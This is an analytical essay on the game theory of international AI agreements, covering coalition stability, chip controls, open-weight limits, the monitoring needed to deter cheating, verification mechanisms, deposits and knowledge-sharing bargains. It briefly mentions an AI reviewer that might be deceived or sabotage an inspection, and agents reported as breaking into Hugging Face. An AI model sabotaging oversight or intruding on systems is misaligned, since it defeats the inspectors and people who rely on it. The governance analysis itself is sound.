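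Even a party that loses no customers may prefer to stay outside and let others show restraint. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in his theory of self-enforcing environmental treaties. Suppose each party that shows restraint loses 2.5 units but gives every party, including itself, 1 unit of safety. A party that shows restraint alone has a net loss of 1.5 units, so no party will do it alone.

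Members of a coalition decide together and count the benefit to all of them. In a coalition of two, each act of restraint brings a total benefit of 2 units and a loss of 2.5, so neither member holds back. Adding a third member raises the benefit to 3 units, which makes restraint worthwhile because the benefit now exceeds the loss.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
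|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9 |

When a member leaves a coalition of four or more, the others continue because at least three remain. The member that leaves saves 2.5 units and loses only the 1 unit of safety that its own restraint gave it, so it is 1.5 units better off. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain. None of those three can gain by leaving, because the other two would stop as well. No outsider gains by joining them either, because its payoff would fall from 3 units to 1.5.

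The number of parties in the world doesn't affect this result, but the more there are, the more they lose. If there are ten, the stable coalition produces 22.5 units in total, while restraint by all ten would produce 75. If there are a hundred, the figures are 292.5 and 9,750.

A penalty of more than 1.5 units for leaving makes a coalition of everyone stable, because each party then does better to stay. But a penalty that large usually requires many members. Suppose each member can take 0.2 units from each outsider, for example by restricting trade. Eight members can take 1.6 units, so a ninth party does better to join them, and so does every party after that. Seven can take only 1.4, so their coalition shrinks back to three.

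Penalties also hurt the members that impose them. If a member loses 0.1 units for each outsider it punishes, three members facing seven outsiders would each lose 0.7, more than the 0.5 they each gain from their agreement. The United States and China could punish outsiders more effectively than two average countries, because so much of the world's trade and chip production depends on them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every country eventually joined. The threat to trade probably helped, but so did affordable substitutes. A limit on AI architectures would have an equivalent to those substitutes only if the permitted designs stayed competitive.

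Barrett's example assumes that each party's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. AI may be different because a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe. If ten parties benefited only when all ten held back, a party that left would drop from 7.5 units to nothing, so everyone would want to stay. But one party that didn't believe in the danger could then make the others' restraint pointless. Only parties able to build a dangerous model matter in this case, and controls on chips could keep their number small.

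### Chip controls and trade penalties

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying outsiders both AI chips and the machines that make them. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If China, the United States and their close allies cooperated, other countries would find it virtually impossible to produce comparable chips. Chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

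This plan depends on China, which is trying to build its own supply chain and would be the most important outsider if it didn't join. The plan also makes efficient designs more valuable to everyone who can't buy chips, as American export controls already do in China.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. The team expects a state with little compute to need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the team's own 20-fold estimate, which implies that a ten-thousandfold disadvantage would last about three years. Progress would probably be slower for an outsider with no leading models to copy, but the members couldn't rely on their advantage lasting decades.

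The team proposes that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that those services can't undercut members' companies that comply. Those companies would still face this competition in other markets.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. The innovation argument is weaker against a limit on architecture research, which is meant to prevent some kinds of innovation, but retaliation and higher prices would be just as likely.

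An import ban would also work badly against open weights. A company can download a model once and run it on its own computers, so a government would have to police what companies do within its borders. It would at least know what to look for, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its architecture.

The team proposes that, as a last resort, member states sabotage or seize the hardware of any project that approaches superintelligence. It cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a dangerous program. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and attacking another state's data centres could start a war.

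### Limits on research and on releasing weights

The draft treaty also tries to stop companies and researchers from escaping the rules by moving abroad. Its "do-not-assist" rule would bar member countries' people and organizations from supporting or publishing forbidden research anywhere in the world. Members would pay for jobs in safer research, which would make it more expensive for other countries to hire the members' experts.

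Penalties for passing on new discoveries would reach the funders and universities behind much open-source work, but they would also restrict ordinary scientific discussion. When a reader of *AI 2040* proposed such penalties, one of the plan's creators replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it.

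A limit on releasing weights is narrower. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a complete ban, so that developers publish a model only as openly as its risk assessment justifies. These tiers could work alongside an architecture limit if the assessment covered how readable a model's reasoning is. However, the paper found that developers and countries have no common standards for deciding when to release weights, and a developer refused permission in one country could publish in another.

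Many companies inside a future agreement would oppose such a limit. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem that gives people more control over the technology they use. Foundation Capital, an investor that shares the letter's position, reports in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that more than 200 organizations signed the letter and that OpenAI and Google added their names.

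The signatories have a security argument as well as a commercial one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article answers that criminals change their methods within a week and hospitals can't update their defenses that fast.

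Plan A combines openness about research with a ban on advanced open-weight models. Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, called it misleading to present this as close to mandatory open source. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives two reasons for treating algorithms and weights differently. Outsiders can check code and training data more easily than weights, which are still mostly uninterpretable numbers. Removing the safeguards from a finished model also takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

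The second reason is stronger than the first. A commenter wrote that they would rather have a model's weights than its code and data when auditing one of today's models, because many methods for examining a model need only the weights. One of the plan's creators admitted that most of the training data would stay in a closed database anyway, where only AI systems could examine it fully.

The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects instead that the open-weights ban could let a government watch much of what its citizens do. If nobody can download an advanced model, people have to use AI on computers that governments can monitor. One of the plan's creators replied that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban".

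That concession makes particular sense for an architecture limit. New designs are already published under Plan A, so a ban on open weights wouldn't keep those designs from a state that could train its own models. The ban would mainly stop people with few chips from modifying a finished model. Members could instead allow open weights for permitted designs and forbid them for the rest. Companies like Z.ai could then keep publishing, and the open-source community would have less reason to fight the limit.

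## How much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable?

Members of an agreement have to worry about one another as well as outsiders, since any member could be secretly working on a forbidden design. No monitoring system would catch every violation, but to deter cheating, a system only has to catch violations often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### The chance of detection that deters

In Gan's example, a country gets C = 2.5 if both sides keep the agreement, T = 3.2 if it cheats and its rival never responds, and R = 1.0 in an open race. Suppose the rival has a probability q of discovering the cheating in time, and then starts racing too. On average, cheating brings

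q × R + (1 − q) × T

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if C is no smaller than this, which means

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

The threshold is low because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5, more than twice as much, if its rival responds in time.

At this threshold, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed, so the agreement depends on deterring governments from trying. A government that underestimates the chance of detection, or that wants control of AI more than its rivals assume, may try anyway and would probably succeed. By comparison, the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban aims to detect at least 90% of 1-kiloton explosions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). In Gan's example, limiting successful cheating to 10% of attempts would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence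 does.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. The second and third rows below assume, as before, that complying with an architecture limit saves no money. The last row adds a fine to Gan's original example.

| Assumption | Gain if cheating succeeds | Loss if it fails | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Restraint costs as much as development | 1.3 | 0.9 | 59% |
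| The same, but the defector wins only 70% of control | 0.34 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Gan's example with a fine of 1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 22% |

An architecture limit could therefore need slightly less certainty than a pause or almost twice as much, depending on how much the forbidden design is worth.

### What the monitoring costs

Gan builds the same condition into a game in which monitoring costs money. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly decides whether to pause or advance.

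The level of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings per month that it would produce about a country that was cheating. The response window, w, is the number of months in which the other country can still act on a finding before it loses its position. The probability of a finding within the window is

1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches the 32% threshold when m is at least ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

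With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A system this slow can still deter cheating because findings arrive at random, and about a third of them would come within the first year.

Each country pays 27m for monitoring, where m is the number of findings per month. It gains 1.5 from having an agreement instead of a race, so it will not accept a level above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At the start, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs 0.86, more than half of that gain. When the window is 6.9 months long, the monitoring needed costs as much as the agreement is worth, and with a shorter window it costs more. Even at the highest level the countries would pay for, the chance of catching a violation within 12 months is only 49%, so in this example they could not afford the 90% standard of the nuclear test ban.

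The monitoring cost in Gan's example is also an assumption, and it may be too high. Plan A's creators think the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. They also think about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. If they are right, monitoring those sites would use up far less of the gain from cooperation than it does in Gan's example. But neither estimate accounts for the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, and searching for undeclared sites would cost extra.

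### Would the other side really respond?

Monitoring deters nobody if the country that discovers cheating does nothing about it. By that time it has already paid for the monitoring, so it only compares an open race (R) with waiting while its rival advances (S). From the formulas for R and S, Gan derives the condition under which racing is better:

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the share of strategic control the country would recover, multiplied by its chance of surviving the race. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else the country values. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Because the left side is larger, the country would race, and a rival should expect it to.

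The leader's threat to race stops being credible if a race is too dangerous. Gan's simulation of AI progress has much higher risks than the example: an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. With those figures, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. The monitoring then becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so an agreement could hold for just over four months. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the threat is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that neither country will pay for the monitoring after the first few days.

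Under an architecture limit, a threat to respond to cheating by adopting the forbidden design is hard to believe, because the party making the threat may sincerely believe the design is unsafe. A threat of fines or a halt to chip sales would be easier to believe. Plan A's threat of mutual chip destruction is harder to believe, at least for minor violations.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in Gan's simulation is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and copying adds less progress as the gap closes.

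Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that begins later therefore starts with more computing power and catches up sooner, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Slowest average time to a finding that still deters | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
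|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 without any agreement, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for monitoring. The last date at which they would still cooperate is month 18.9.

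This date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and by then too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to overtake the leader before the leader restarts. At double the price, the countries never reach an agreement. The date also depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

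The last date also moves earlier if a country needs time to restart its own program after a finding. A one-month delay moves it to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. By the same formula, a country that needed more than about five months to respond could not have an agreement. This is a serious constraint for AI developers, which can take months to train a new main model.

A fixed deadline for detection would also become too long as the pause continued. A system that finds every violation within ten months is good enough at the start. A year later, a cheating country needs only 8.6 months to overtake, so detection could come too late. Gan suggests standards that tighten over time, or an earlier restart. A 1989 American assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty, cited by Gan, treated collecting information, judging what it means and preparing a response as separate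 steps. All three have to be finished before the cheating country can overtake.

The countries can also make the agreement last longer by making it more valuable. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research and verify it. Applying that reduction to the example moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because each country would lose more if the agreement collapsed.

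These dates follow from values that Gan chose and aren't predictions of how long a treaty would last. Even with adequate monitoring, both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

### Rivals at nearly the same level

A country that is far behind has to close the gap before cheating puts it in front, which gives the leader time to notice. The leader has less time when its rival is closer. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original price, but both would at half the price, at least at the start.

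If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, so the window as first defined is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to decide the race. No agreement is possible if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, but if 12 months is needed, the countries can cooperate until month 12.4.

An agreement can also fail because the two sides expect different outcomes from a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperation and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves to month 2.9.

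The leading American companies are probably closer to one another in AI capability than the United States is to China, as the companies' near-simultaneous results in mathematics suggest. If so, a pact between companies would need faster detection of cheating than a treaty between the two countries.

### A secret architecture shortens the window too

Gan doesn't model the discovery of new architectures, but we can use the formulas to infer its effect. Suppose the follower secretly has a design that lets it do the same research with half the computing power. Because its computing power doubles every six months, its research then goes as fast as it otherwise would have six months later. The window at the start of the pause shrinks from 12 months to 10.3, and the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 12.9.

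A fourfold gain in efficiency moves the date to month 6.9. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer raised efficiency by a factor of 7.2. A gain of that size would leave less than two months, and a tenfold gain would make an agreement impossible from the start.

This calculation generously assumes that a more efficient design speeds up all of the follower's own research. It also assumes that the leader makes no progress, but under an architecture limit the leader would keep improving its permitted models, so the follower would have further to go. Both points suggest that the window is longer than calculated here.

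However, governments can't see a rival's unpublished design, whereas they can count most chips and tighten their monitoring as the numbers grow. Cautious parties would therefore have to plan for a shorter window than the visible evidence implies, and pay for more monitoring.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, though five help prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher had a general halt in mind but left open which research a treaty would forbid, so much of the catalogue applies to limits on architecture research.

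| Target | Number | Examples | Use against a hidden architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | The best way to learn that a secret project exists |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Can find forbidden work in known laboratories |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of the work AI systems do | Can keep a forbidden design out of monitored data centres |
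| Spread of AI systems and methods | 3 | Security for algorithms, limits on AI systems that can do research | Slows a secret project but doesn't reveal it |

Scher suggests encouraging whistleblowers by copying an American program for reporting financial crime. That program pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

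This works less well against the small teams that automated research makes possible. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 3% chance of reporting it in time. A team of 13 would have a 33% chance of being discovered, just above Gan's threshold, but a team of five would have only a 14% chance. To deter the smaller team, better rewards and protection would have to raise each member's chance of reporting to more than 7%.

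Interviews can reach people who wouldn't come forward on their own. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Under Scher's proposal, inspectors would ask AI researchers whether they had done any forbidden work since the rules took effect, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Lie detectors are unreliable, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

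For known laboratories, Scher prefers automated code review. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This suits architectures well because a model's design is written in its code. It would also expose fewer secrets than a human inspector from a rival country would. But outsiders would need proof that every review covered all of the code. They would also need to trust the reviewing system, which could make mistakes, be deceived or even sabotage the inspection.

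Before every large training run, inspectors or an automated system could also check that each method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. A developer needs many chips to exploit a promising design fully, and inspectors would be watching most large clusters. These checks are probably the most useful mechanism for a limit on scaling up, although they can't detect a run in a secret data centre.

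Some of Scher's other mechanisms work better for a halt than for an architecture limit. A sudden jump in a model's abilities is suspicious under a halt that bans any improvement to AI, but it is weak evidence of cheating under an architecture limit, because permitted models also improve. Measuring a data centre's electricity use might show whether it is training a model or serving customers, but is much less likely to show which architecture the model uses.

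Several weak detection methods can be adequate together. Three independent methods, each with a 12% chance of finding a violation in time, would together just reach the 32% threshold. In practice the methods aren't independent, because a project with few staff and its own hidden chips could escape all three.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research and a project needs little besides chips. A comment under *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, while half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s.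 The post's author replied that the figure leaves out the chance of discovering the project later.

The law would deter some people whom inspectors never reach. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut total effort on forbidden research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies better to companies and individual researchers than to a government that has decided to cheat.

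Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering could begin soon after an agreement. Scher and Thiergart concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that most technical methods still needed years of research, although physical inspections could often replace them. Many of these tools would also help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate science, so a treaty would have to restrict how governments use them.

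### Does fast detection hold an agreement together?

Gan's game treats the length of the window as given and asks how much monitoring it requires. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in safeguards, ask how much of an advantage the first defector gets. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at V. A party that loses the race, or suffers a catastrophe, gets nothing. Defection is then unprofitable if

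V × (1 − D) × P < 1

where D is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and P is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that V is at most 1.5 and D at least 10%. If V is 1.5 and D is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as P is below 74%. If evenly matched rivals could detect a defection immediately, the defector would gain no head start and P would stay near 50%. Slow detection lets the defector build a lead, which raises P. The result depends heavily on how much the parties want to win. If V is 2 and D is still 10%, P has to stay below 56%, so detection would have to be almost immediate. If V is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above one third, even a party that was certain to win would do better to keep the agreement.

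The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy them, which makes a race more tempting.

The paper uses the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only provide evidence of how their owner uses them, and either side can withdraw at any time. In the other, the chips block forbidden work, and neither side can change the rules alone.

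The second kind prevents a sudden exit from the agreement. Without such chips, every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, and if the agreement fails, all of them can use it for forbidden methods at once. *additional research for plan a* reports that Davidson makes a similar objection to Plan A and calls the unused potential "dry tinder". But locked chips could also be dangerous, because if one country found a way around the rules, its rival might need a long time to unlock its own chips.

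Aarne and Petrie therefore think the agreement without locks would usually be more stable, because the other side can respond as soon as it learns of a violation. They would change their minds if a country could win, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking out, but in April 2025 they did not find that plausible.

The two arguments are compatible, because quick detection can make an agreement less likely to collapse even if a large stock of ready chips makes a collapse more dangerous. For an architecture limit, the most worrying case is a party that prepares a forbidden design in secret and then leaves openly. Its rivals would learn of the exit immediately but would have no comparable design to respond with. To prevent this, monitoring would have to detect the secret search for the design.

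One answer to the tinder problem is to limit the number of chips instead of the methods, which would be easier to enforce. Davidson's objection suggests this approach. The follow-up to Plan A disagrees about the overall effect. It argues that progress from adding chips helps cheats less than progress from inventing better designs, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't.

### False alarms and disputed designs

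Gan's game assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would sometimes accuse a party that had done nothing wrong, and if its rival then started to race, the party would have gained nothing by complying. Let f be the probability of such a false alarm. The threshold becomes

q ≥ 1 − (1 − f) × (C − R) / (T − R)

With no false alarms, the chance that a rival gets a timely alarm when a country cheats has to be the original 32%. This rises to 39% if the country faces a 10% chance of a false alarm when it complies, and to 52% if that chance is 30%. More sensitive monitoring therefore doesn't always deter better, because it can also produce more false alarms.

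An automated search would cause many false alarms. If an automatic reviewer caught 90% of forbidden designs and wrongly flagged 1% of legal ones, it would flag about 18 legal designs in a search as large as ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments. If the search also contained one forbidden design, only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

No government could sensibly start a race on such evidence. It would first have to ask for an explanation, inspect the code and perhaps run the design itself. But each step uses up part of the response window, and in Gan's example a two-month delay makes cooperation end eight months earlier.

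In many disputes, inspectors and the developer would agree on what a model does but disagree about whether it counts as a new architecture. For example, a version of attention with a slightly larger memory may be a routine improvement or a step toward hidden reasoning, and the developer gains from calling it routine.

Scher's proposal to register research plans in advance would settle some of these cases. A laboratory would describe each experiment before running it, and an automated system could approve most of them quickly. If a registered experiment later turned out to be forbidden, the mistake would be the reviewers', but failing to register an experiment would be a clear violation whatever its design. An automated search could easily file its own descriptions. The proposal's weakness, as Scher notes, is that people can't reliably predict where research will lead. A limit based on opaque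 serial depth would partly avoid this problem.

Some violations will be real but small. Aarne and Petrie describe a range of suspicious behavior, from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They think an agreement's survival may depend on how well states handle the cases in between. If states can only respond by racing, a minor breach will either go unpunished or destroy the agreement.

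Aarne and Petrie think that the parties could recover from a violation that hadn't produced a large lead. The offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to make up for the lost trust. Recovery would be easier after an unregistered experiment than after the discovery of a hidden data centre, because the other side would reasonably ask how many more hidden data centres the offender had.

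## Could payments or shared benefits keep parties in the agreement?

Inspections and penalties discourage violations. Members could also reward compliance by giving one another money, technology or a share of the eventual profits. Such side payments might persuade a reluctant party to join, or keep a member from cheating, but an offer that does one may not do the other.

### Payments and deposits

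In Gan's example, both countries want to join because the agreement is worth 2.5 to each, while an open race is worth only 1.0. But each would get 3.2 by cheating if it weren't caught in time.

Two identical countries can't remove that temptation by paying each other. If each pays the other half a unit for complying, both still have 2.5. If one is caught cheating and both payments stop, it loses the half unit it was receiving but saves the half unit it was paying.

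A deposit works better. Both countries give money to a neutral custodian, who returns it at the end unless inspectors catch them cheating. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violation in time, well below the 32% that would deter a country without a deposit. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.76 on average, or 0.26 more than compliance. A deposit of 1.3 units cancels this gain, because a 20% chance of losing 1.3 costs 0.26. If the chance of detection is q, the smallest deposit that deters is

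(T − C) / q − (T − R)

| Chance of detection | Deposit in Gan's example | Deposit if restraint costs as much as development |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 50% | None | 0.4 |

In this example, everything a country values, including full strategic control, totals 5 units. With a 10% chance of detection, the country would have to deposit nearly all 5, so deposits can make up for slightly weak monitoring but can't replace it. The right-hand column is probably closer to the case of an architecture limit.

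False alarms make deposits less useful. If inspectors wrongly take an honest country's deposit 10% of the time, and the false alarm has no other consequence, the deposit needed at a 20% detection rate doubles to 2.6 units. An honest country then expects to lose 0.26 units, which makes joining less attractive. The custodian also shouldn't give the forfeited money to the other side, because that side would then profit from a false accusation.

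Side payments help when the parties differ. Suppose the leader would hold 60% of strategic control and the follower 40%. A 17% chance of detection would deter the leader from cheating, but the follower has more to gain, so deterring it would take a 43% chance. If the leader promises to pay the follower 0.28 units at the end, provided both have complied, a 32% chance is enough to deter both. By Gan's formulas, they could then cooperate until about month 15 of the pause instead of month 2.9.

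Even identical countries can gain from a benefit that exists only while both comply. If both do safety research at the leader's level, as Gan suggests, compliance is worth about 2.6 to each instead of 2.5, and the deposit needed with a 20% chance of detection falls from 1.3 to 0.8. The arrangement still lengthens the agreement as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't help the follower catch up, but real safety methods can also make a model more useful, so governments might be more reluctant to share them.

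### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the leader offers to share its knowledge. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In their model, two states accumulate AI discoveries. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The first state to discover it receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leader keeps the whole benefit of a discovery until the other state also has it, and then the two split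 the benefit.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both race permanently from then on. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives tested technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

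Whether both accept depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without receiving anything.

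Lower stakes can prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss in their model from 4 to 1, the leader would not share, whatever the size of its lead, because it had less to lose from a race. They measure the lead in discoveries and don't convert it into months, so the model can't show whether the gap between the United States and China is one at which a deal could work.

Sharing knowledge can keep an agreement together when cash payments would fail. If the leader gives the laggard only money, the gap between them keeps growing and the laggard becomes less of a threat, so the leader may eventually be able to stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard would foresee this and start racing just before the payments ended. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it begins. A single large payment at the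 start is no better, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager found that this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Automated research makes quick discoveries more likely, but it also makes transformative AI less likely to be far off. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only cash works.

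The bargain can survive without full verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research in secret. A laggard that cheats still has to pay for its research, can't openly use what it finds, and risks an accident that would expose it. It also receives the leader's older discoveries whether it cheats or not. Cheating therefore isn't worthwhile under some conditions, such as when accidents are likely or transformative AI is many periods away.

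In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must share one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries, and the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager obtained these results numerically for particular values, and in each version only one side's work was hidden. If automation makes secret research cheap and the breakthrough seems close, the laggard has much more reason to cheat.

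The bargain also differs from an architecture limit because the leader continues toward transformative AI and only the laggard stops. If a limit bound both parties, the leader could share its best permitted designs for as long as the laggard avoided forbidden ones. The laggard's threat to race would then also have to deter the leader from pursuing forbidden designs. It could do so only if the laggard stayed fairly close behind.

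Sharing too much also carries a risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to its rival, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If so, a leader that shares enough to close the gap could cause the risky use it was trying to prevent.

The model is based on a real bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected that they were getting nothing in return, so the superpowers added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, according to Stafford and Trager, but only nine have done so. Alliances with nuclear powers also gave many countries less reason to build their own.

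It is less clear that sharing nuclear technology was safe. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons, though one of the studies they cite also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons program. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" about whether the system has done more harm than good. AI may be harder to share safely. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but much of the software and expertise behind a permitted AI design would also help a developer build a forbidden one.

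### Why verification may leave a final sprint

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the end of a race, when two rivals could each deploy AGI at any moment. Tan first posted the model in December 2025. V is the value of AGI if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage that each side suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of deployment. The side that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

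Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Deploying second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a side prefers. A side deploys as soon as V reaches

I / [π(1 − 2S)]

For example, suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each side 20, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Each side is willing to deploy once V reaches 1.25, even if the damage from a catastrophe doubles. But the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss for the side that deploys only when V is above 6.25, and for the two sides combined only when V is above 11.25. Tan calls the range in which a side deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region".

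The damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that a side that waits faces the same risk from its rival. If waiting led the rival to wait too, or gave both more time for safety work, a larger catastrophe would give each side more reason to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. They model two firms that see each other's progress, can change speed at any time, and earn profits throughout. If the shared risk is high enough, the firms won't race forever. If it is low, racing is the only outcome, and at levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. A firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. This model seems to fit the years before a decisive breakthrough better, while Tan's seems to fit the last few days before it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can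 hide new capabilities until deployment.

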